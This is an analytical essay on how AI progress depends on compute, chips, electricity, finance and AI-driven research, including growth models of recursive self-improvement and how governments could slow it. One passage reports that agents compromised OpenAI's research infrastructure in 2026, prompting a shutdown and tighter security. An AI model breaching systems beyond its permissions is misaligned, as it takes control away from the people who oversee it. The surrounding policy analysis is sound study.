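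The next algorithmic gain could be harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test, as the more efficient versions of attention did for Sanderson. Barnett found that the compute required for innovations that used significant resources doubled every year. If that continues, a fixed stock of research chips will be able to run fewer of the most demanding experiments each year.

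This also limits what Patel and Han's result can show. They held the compute for each training run constant, but the people who developed those recipes and datasets worked in an industry whose budgets were growing. The result therefore doesn't show how much progress there would be with a fixed supply of chips for research.

### Multiplying two rates

A sign of a bad argument is that it treats algorithmic progress and compute growth as independent. If compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute does grow twelvefold that year. The mistake is to assume that one rate would stay the same if the other changed, for example by claiming that effective compute would still triple every year if compute stopped growing.

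Suppose that of the threefold gain, a factor of 2 came from new methods and better data, and a factor of 1.5 came from existing methods working better at a larger scale. A fourfold increase in compute produced that 1.5, so the scale-dependent part grows as *C*^0.29, because ln 1.5 / ln 4 is 0.29. The two ways of calculating then give different forecasts for slower growth in compute:

| Yearly growth in compute | Effective compute if the rates are independent | Effective compute with scale-dependence |
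|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 times | 12 times |
| 2 times | 6 times | 4.9 times |
| None | 3 times | 2 times |

While compute keeps growing fourfold, both calculations give the same answer, so the error would go unnoticed through years of accurate forecasts. It appears only when compute growth slows, which is what a debate about limiting chips is about. Even the factor of 2 in the last row assumes that researchers could still run all the experiments they needed.

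## Testing whether AI research by AI makes progress self-sustaining

The calculations so far assume that researchers are people, whose numbers depend on budgets. But AI systems now do part of the research, creating a feedback loop in which each better model helps developers build the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for such a loop in 1965. He argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

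People call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. Some use the term for any contribution models make to better models, according to two researchers writing for METR (2026). Others require faster-than-exponential growth, or AI that improves itself without people. A common mistake is to treat evidence for the weak definition as evidence for the stronger ones. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and that alone never made progress unstoppable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

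### The growth equation

Economists usually model research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*)*I*^*λ*

For AI, *A* is software efficiency, *I* is research input, and *θ* is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent *β* is how quickly discoveries get harder as efficiency rises, and *λ* is how much adding researchers at a given moment speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. *λ* is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.

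The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*. When *λ* is 1, solving the equation gives *A* ∝ (cumulative research)^*r*, so each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *K*. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to *AK*, and the equation becomes:

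(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θK*^*λ* *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

If *r* is above 1, *λ* is larger than *β*, and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, even with no new chips. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls because the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the AI workforce. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

In a simplified example, a lucky discovery doubles efficiency, which doubles the number of AI researchers, and their extra work eventually yields another *r* doublings. Those doublings add more researchers, and each later round yields *r* times as many doublings as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, the total is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, which approaches 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 doublings. Efficiency levels off at about ten times what it would have been without the discovery. If *r* is 1.2, the total is 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + …, which keeps growing, passing 7 doublings after five rounds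 and reaching about 26 after ten.

The full equation also gives how long each doubling of efficiency takes. With *λ* at 1 and *r* at 0.7, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. With *r* at 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last. If the first took six months, all the later ones would fit into roughly the next four years, and efficiency would become infinite on a fixed date. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the equation must fail before then.

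It would fail partly because each trip around the loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot become infinite on a fixed date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose developers need at least three months to train and test each new model. Ten rounds with *r* at 1.2 would then take at least two and a half years. Growth would still be faster than exponential, but efficiency would be finite at every date, and people would have at least three months to react between one model and the next.

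### Estimates of the returns to research

For the whole economy, *r* seems to be far below 1. The best-known data come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who argued that ideas are getting harder to find. American research input grew 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew 1.41%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an *r* of 0.27. Bloom's team estimated 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.25 with a different statistical method.

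Bloom's result for computer chips is often used to argue against an intelligence explosion. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* (Harris, 2024) describes the philosopher David Thorstad's version of this argument. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put far more money and labour into research, and by one estimate research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad expects AI research to get harder in the same way.

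He is probably right that it will, but the chip data do not imply a low *r*. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. Chip research still wasn't self-sustaining, because chips did not do the research. In the comments on Harris's summary, Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle. He treats them as one of several reasons to demand strong evidence.

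In the economy-wide data, research input and productivity both grew so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating *β* from *λ*. They could not statistically rule out that *λ* is zero, which would mean that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. The ratio of the two growth rates measures the return to research only if the research caused the productivity growth.

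*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives estimates for AI software in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability is above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of both inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple ratio for language models. They take Ho's 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, rounded to a tripling every year, and assume that research inputs also tripled. That gives ln 3/ln 3, or exactly 1. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, and putting those into the same formula shows how little anyone knows about *r*:

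| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* if research inputs triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The two lowest figures come from Gundlach's work on scale-dependent innovations. They matter here because a self-sustaining loop would have to work without growth in training compute, and progress may then be closer to the small-scale figure. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers were paying for such methods. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would look for methods that suit the compute they had. Nobody knows how many such methods there are.

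### When chips hold back the researchers

The equation above also assumes that more AI researchers can do more research on the same chips. The main objection is that they would soon be waiting for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this with a standard formula for combining two inputs. Here *K* is now the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and *γ* is the weight on compute:

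*F* = [*γK*^*s* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*s*]^(1/*s*), with *s* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*F* is the effective amount of research. The important number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If *σ* is above 1, a large enough team can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If *σ* is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve. The table shows the effect of adding labour when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

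| Research labour | Research with *σ* = 0.5 | Research with *σ* = 1 | Research with *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

With *σ* at 0.5, a million times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The condition for an explosion therefore depends on *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, the condition is still that *r* exceeds 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* × (1 − *γ*) must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must be above 2. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires discoveries to get easier as software improves, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

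They estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by greatly increasing the compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gives a *σ* of 2.58, which implies that a limited supply of chips would not prevent an explosion.

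Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can afford. Each operation became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. On this assumption, they estimate *σ* at −0.10. *σ* cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

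So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates of *σ*, but a ratio that changed over time could make both wrong.

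The disagreement is about how well researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a company can run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. AI could ease the bottleneck by improving these predictions, but the earlier evidence on scale-dependent innovations suggests that some of the most valuable methods show little benefit in small tests.

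People can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better AI lets more copies run on the same chips. It also shrinks the share of tasks that need a human, which can matter more. If people must do a tenth of the work, and each step has to wait for the one before, even infinitely fast AI makes the project at most ten times as fast. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't be used to settle the dispute over chips.

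### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues measure the whole loop by multiplying three numbers:

*r* × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and efficiency in natural logarithms. They estimate from Epoch's data that the last term is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop is self-sustaining when each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

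To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.) The difference is 16 points. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. By 2026, staff at Anthropic were estimating that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. This gives the loop a strength of roughly 0.56. By the same calculation as before, one lucky doubling would lead to about 2.3 doublings in all before the effect faded.

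The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain is only 4.4% per point. Gains in particular tasks also overstate the gain in research, since labour is only one input to research.

The conclusion is still uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the recent gain may be higher. If AI made research 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the gain over those six would be about 18% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, and two of them say in their note for METR that they cannot rule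 out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, even making that process free would cut the total cost only by half. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down until AI learned to improve the other process. AI might also get much better at tasks that software can check, including many kinds of AI research, while improving slowly at the rest. In that case, the loop could be self-sustaining by this measure without much affecting the economy.

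### What agents achieve on their own

METR tested how far agents get without help on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The test is hard because contributors have already broken the record dozens of times. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimates that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to make training another 1% faster.

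METR gave agents a recent record to improve and counted the cost of running both the agents and their experiments. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements. At small budgets they did better than human labour of the same cost, but they soon ran out of ideas, and human labour became the better use of money at a budget no higher than about $3,000. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR measured them again.

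This pattern suggests that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then stall, so running ten times as many would not produce ten times the progress. METR concludes that agents working alone have not dramatically changed progress on this problem. However, METR says its software for running the agents was probably inefficient. METR also did not test people working with agents, which is how companies mostly use them, and the models it tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

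### What companies report about themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, is the most detailed account of AI's role in the company's own work. All of its figures are self-reported. It reports that by mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

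As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the figure of 3.1 measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a full workday to the count. Over the six months before OpenAI published these figures, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote.

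OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its supply of compute had grown a lot over the same period, so the increase does not show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It also says compute may become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

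Cunningham and colleagues cite similar increases reported by Anthropic. The company says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, since a company can write eight times as much code to test ideas that are only slightly better.

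Measures of results are more useful than measures of activity, and they are mixed. METR's November assessment put progress at Anthropic at 1.9 times its earlier pace, a figure that was not determined by the company's own judgement of its productivity. This is the best evidence so far of a change. Naam's analysis points the other way, since OpenAI's performance on real work improved more slowly from June to October than benchmarks predicted, while its researchers' use of agents was rising quickly. The economists he cites attribute much of the recent acceleration to higher spending.

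In the discussion of Harris's summary, Thorstad distinguished accelerated growth, which has moved to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, which keeps moving to higher rates. A single rise to 1.9 times the old pace is accelerated growth, and a loop well below the threshold could produce it. A series of further rises while chips and staff stayed constant would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. No frontier company has held them constant, so there has been no clean test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give some teams more labour and others more experimental compute. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

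### What a strong loop would mean for stopping progress

A self-sustaining loop can still be slowed or stopped, because it depends on the chips it already has. In the growth equation, the number of chips multiplies the growth rate whatever the value of *r*, so with no chips there is no progress. With *λ* at 1, halving the chips halves the pace at every level of efficiency, in weak and explosive loops alike, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long. In the example with *r* at 1.2, halving the chips would mean that efficiency became infinite after about nine years instead of about four and a half.

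The strength of the loop affects which restrictions would work. If the loop is below the threshold, freezing the chip supply is enough to make progress slow down over time. If it is above the threshold, progress would keep accelerating on the frozen supply, so a government would have to take chips away from AI research or control what companies do with them. The government would also have less time to act. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the eleventh takes less than two. A strong loop is therefore a good reason not to delay limits, though it does little to show that they would fail.

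Whether governments can interrupt the loop also depends on what AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between AI improving software, AI designing better chips, and AI and robots manufacturing more chips. Better software can run on chips companies have already installed, so export controls on new chips would not interrupt that loop. Designing and making better chips depends on specialised companies that governments can regulate, such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML.

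Better models also earn revenue that pays for more chips, which forms another loop. Cunningham and colleagues, building on a theory by Tom Davidson and coauthors, show that the strengths of such loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.56 and a revenue loop with a strength of 0.5 would each fade alone, but their combined strength exceeds 1, so progress would accelerate. This acceleration would depend on customers, investors and chip factories, so it would be easier to interrupt than a loop that needed only software.

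OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can interrupt the loop, but also that a narrow restriction may achieve little. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a few weeks later OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, so he evidently thought people could still control the research.

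On August 7, OpenAI imposed tighter security rules on work with Astra alone. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59%, but researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%, because other models already had a much larger share of the chips. The limit on Astra left nearly all the chips available for research on other models. A limit on total research compute would have prevented this substitution.

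## Measuring dependence on money, chips, power and law

Economists who study manufacturing costs have struggled for decades to separate the effects of causes that grow together, as AI's inputs do. Their best solution was to find a period when production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Researchers can try the same approach on AI.

### Separating production from time

Wright's law ties a technology's cost to cumulative production. A general form of Moore's law ties it to time instead, with cost falling by a fixed percentage every year however much the factories produce. One formula allows for both:

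cost = *c*₀ × *Z*^(−*b*) × *e*^(−*at*)

Here *Z* is cumulative production, which economists call experience, *b* is the strength of its effect on cost, and *a* is the rate at which cost would fall even without further production. People who argue from momentum in effect assume that *a* is large and *b* is small.

Estimating *a* and *b* separately requires cumulative production to grow unevenly, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* finds that cumulative production usually follows a fairly smooth exponential. A running total evens out most of the ups and downs in production. In one wartime series, monthly growth in production varied by about 4.7 percentage points, while growth in the cumulative total varied by only about 0.6 points.

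Lower prices also raise demand, which can make production seem to reduce costs more than it does. Suppose cost and price both fall 5% a year, however much is produced. Demand grows 5% a year by itself and another 1% for every 1% fall in price, so production grows about 10% a year. An economist who plotted cost against cumulative production would find a 29% fall in cost with each doubling and might attribute the whole fall to production.

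### The wartime experiment

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) got around both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, whatever the cost. An official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders soared, levelled off and then fell, so production did not follow a smooth exponential. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut output drastically by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell throughout, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

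The researchers assembled three sets of data and estimated *a* and *b* in each.

| Data | Coverage | Share of decline due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs early and late in the war | 523 products | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | The army's air forces and six supply services | 46% | 54% |

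In the first row, for example, labour hours per unit fell 6.6% a month while cumulative production grew 20.1% a month. The estimated *b* was 0.217, so experience accounts for 0.217 × 20.1, or 4.4 percentage points of the fall, and time for the other 2.2. By these estimates, halving the growth of cumulative production would have slowed the fall in costs by between 20% and 33%. That is an elasticity of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, far from both 0 and 1.

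The shares are rough because they depend on assumptions about how much of each product American factories had made before the war. Still, no plausible assumptions that Lafond and colleagues tried put the share due to time above about 70%. In the contract data, the effect of experience vanishes if each service has its own time trend, but the estimates are then too imprecise to rule out an effect. Products also differed a great deal, and prices rose for the clothing and other common goods that the army bought.

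The improvement that the researchers attribute to "time" is also not necessarily due to internal momentum. Federal spending on military research grew very fast during the war, and they had no monthly figures for it by product, so the government may have paid for some of that improvement through research funding.

Nobody has done an equally good study of AI, where there are few such shocks and most are recent.

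### The funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s

AI has lost much of its funding twice, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver most of what its researchers had promised, and government funding for it fell sharply. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut funding for open-ended AI research in the early 1970s. Funding fell again from about 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and DARPA cut its AI budget.

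Research continued on a small scale. Academics kept working on neural networks, and in 1989 a team at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcode digits. Today's systems descend from that work, so the winters are good evidence that ideas can survive a loss of funding. They are poor evidence of how much funding cuts slow progress, partly because nobody kept a capability index at the time. Funders also withdrew largely because progress had disappointed them, so slow progress was at least as much a cause of the cuts as a result of them.

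Researchers in those years also benefited from other industries' demand for computers. Banks, engineers and eventually households kept buying them, and chips with twice as many transistors arrived about every two years whether or not anybody funded AI. A funding cut today would be different, because AI companies and the cloud companies that serve them are now the main buyers of the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, there would be less money to develop the next generation of chips.

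### Export controls and the Chinese lag

American export controls come closest to a proper experiment, because the government imposed them for strategic reasons and they applied to some developers but not others. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits.

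Chinese models have stayed behind ever since, though not by much. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap looks smaller on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, but a percentage like this can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly the score rises.

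Even a lag in months depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Comparing it with the next American model above or below gives a lag that is too long or too short, so scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both groups. Epoch's figures for open-weight models show how much the method can matter. Anyone can download these models, and the best are now Chinese. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed models. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points is nearly seven months.

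DeepSeek is the best-known counterexample to the claim that the controls work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored past models on the benchmarks that mattered when each model came out. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, scored 94.1 points, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In May 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. Many people concluded that Chinese companies could do without the best American chips.

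DeepSeek still relied on powerful chips. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), it used Nvidia's H800, which was designed to comply with the first round of export controls. The H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than Nvidia's best chip but could calculate about as fast. DeepSeek's engineers did well to work around the slow connections, and their success shows that the first controls were weak. It is much less informative about what they could have achieved with half as much computation.

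### Does scarcity cure itself?

Believers in momentum respond to evidence about shortages by arguing that shortages lead to changes that end them. When chips run short, their price rises, which makes it profitable to build more factories. Developers who cannot get enough chips also have a strong reason to find methods that use fewer. On this view, a restriction that looks severe at first would have little effect after a few years.

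There is evidence for this. OpenAI turned to training methods that needed less compute in 2025 when it was short of chips, and *U.S. Technological Containment* describes a similar shift in China towards efficient models and better software. Cloutier and colleagues also find that open models are catching up faster. In each new period, open models matched the first closed model in about half the time it had taken in the period before, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

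The export controls allow a more precise test of the reply. If they had slowed Chinese progress and nothing had compensated, the lag would have grown. For example, if Chinese models had been seven months behind at the start of 2023 and then improved at three quarters of the American pace, after three years they would have made 27 months' worth of American progress and been 16 months behind. The largest gap Epoch found is 14 months and the average is seven, so Chinese developers have improved at about the American pace despite worse access to chips, which supports the reply.

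But a follower's pace depends partly on the leader's, because copying a method takes less compute than finding it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead and the others work out how. They also measure how long it takes to match the *first* model of a period. When the updated R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI had already released o3. We would therefore expect a steady lag if chips mattered a great deal at the frontier and rather little for following it.

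If scarcity is as productive as claimed in the reply, a restricted developer's better methods should at some point outweigh its shortage of chips and put it in the lead. By Epoch's measure, this has never happened. One reason is that efficient methods spread. If a Chinese company has a quarter of its rival's compute and doubles its efficiency, the gap in effective compute narrows from four times to two. If it then publishes the method, as DeepSeek did with many of its own, the rival can use it too and the gap returns to four times.

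The claim about supply is weaker. High prices bring in new chips only if manufacturers can make more, and the controls on equipment are meant to prevent that. Much of what China has gained may instead have come through gaps in enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls provide no way to verify who ends up using a chip, detect shipments diverted through other countries, or stop buyers from pooling many weaker chips. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* adds that the rules ban the sale of the best chips to Chinese companies but let them use those chips remotely. If the controls reduced China's compute by much less than they appear to, the small lag is weak evidence about how much progress depends on compute.

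The rest of the lag may not be due to chips. American developers have far more private capital, $285.9 billion in the year the AI Index covers, and would probably have been ahead even without controls. I would not put much weight on any single elasticity from this case. The evidence supports a limited version of the reply, that scarcity and copying let restricted developers stay within about a year of the frontier. It doesn't show how fast the frontier would move if everybody had fewer chips.

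The same body of law can apply to finished models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter from the American government requiring a licence to transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The letter restricted the use of these models but not research on new ones, and Anthropic released an improved Fable later in the year. The case still shows that a government can withdraw legal permission quickly, using an existing statute and one letter.

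### Memory chips and grid connections

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and nearly all of it comes from three manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Memory prices began to rise steeply in late 2025 as orders for data centres outran production. AI progress showed no obvious slowdown, but the shortage was a poor test of how much AI depends on memory, because AI buyers had caused it and could outbid everyone else. Makers of phones and personal computers bore much of the shortage, and Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply data centres. A fire at a memory factory would be a better test because it would reduce production.

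Electricity is a more direct limit, because a data centre cannot operate without a grid connection or its own generators. The Texas grid operator stopped approving new large data-centre connections in August 2026, and the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September. The regulator resumed issuing them on November 17, but Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor two weeks earlier, has promised a new moratorium from January until the legislature passes protections for residents.

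Estimates of how much a pause would affect data center construction differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity in states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that a Texas moratorium lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts. The first figure includes many projects that developers will never build and others that a pause would not affect. Rystad expects companies to complete 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027 to 2030, and only 16% of that expected capacity still needs approval.

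If the pauses lasted another year, Rystad thinks installed capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. With an elasticity of 0.5, that 4% fall would slow AI progress by about 2%. Some projects would move. An analyst quoted in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) expects Texas projects with neither power nor permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere".

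Any effect of the limits would also arrive late. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimates that about three quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027 is already under construction, while most of the capacity due in 2028 is not. So steady progress through 2027 would not show that the limits had failed. Ordinary building delays would also make an effect in 2028 harder to detect, since they already push nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

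New conditions for connecting to the grid may matter more than the pauses. From January, Virginia will require data centres to commit to a connection for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. A company with large profits can afford this, but a developer with no tenant probably can't.

### Who pays, and who could stop paying

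Four companies pay for most of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion, with about $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so at least sometimes supply limits spending more than willingness to pay does. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* lists about $243 billion more from Oracle, SpaceX and the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, although Oracle's figure covers a year that ends in May 2027.

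This spending has begun to exceed what the companies earn. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short a year later. They have borrowed to cover the difference, and since October lenders have demanded more for the risk. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a safe benchmark. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* measured how much spreads had widened in the three months to early December:

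| Borrower | Median rise in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5%, and it plans to issue no more at such rates through 2027. It can still borrow at 7–7.5% with Nvidia chips as security. *Unternehmensanleihen* reports that yields on the best-rated data-centre bonds rose from under 5% to nearly 7% during 2026, and that a Morgan Stanley strategist expects issuing new bonds to become much harder at around 8%. Power shortages add to these financing problems. A rating agency downgraded the bonds of a Chicago data centre's owner when delays to a transmission line pushed the centre's opening into 2028.

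It is too early for any of this to appear in measures of AI capability. Companies trained this autumn's models on chips they had financed long before, and lending has continued. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* cites a Goldman Sachs count of five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion between October 29 and early November. Lenders may also be charging higher spreads because they expect AI revenue to disappoint. In that case, slower progress after a credit squeeze would not prove that the squeeze had caused it.

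If lenders refused to lend, some companies would suffer far more than others. Bank of America, cited by LaC News24, estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short of covering it from their operations. Without loans or cash reserves, they could still spend about $1 trillion, more than the big four and Oracle together plan to spend in 2026. Lenders can therefore slow the whole industry's growth, but they can stop only the companies that depend on them.

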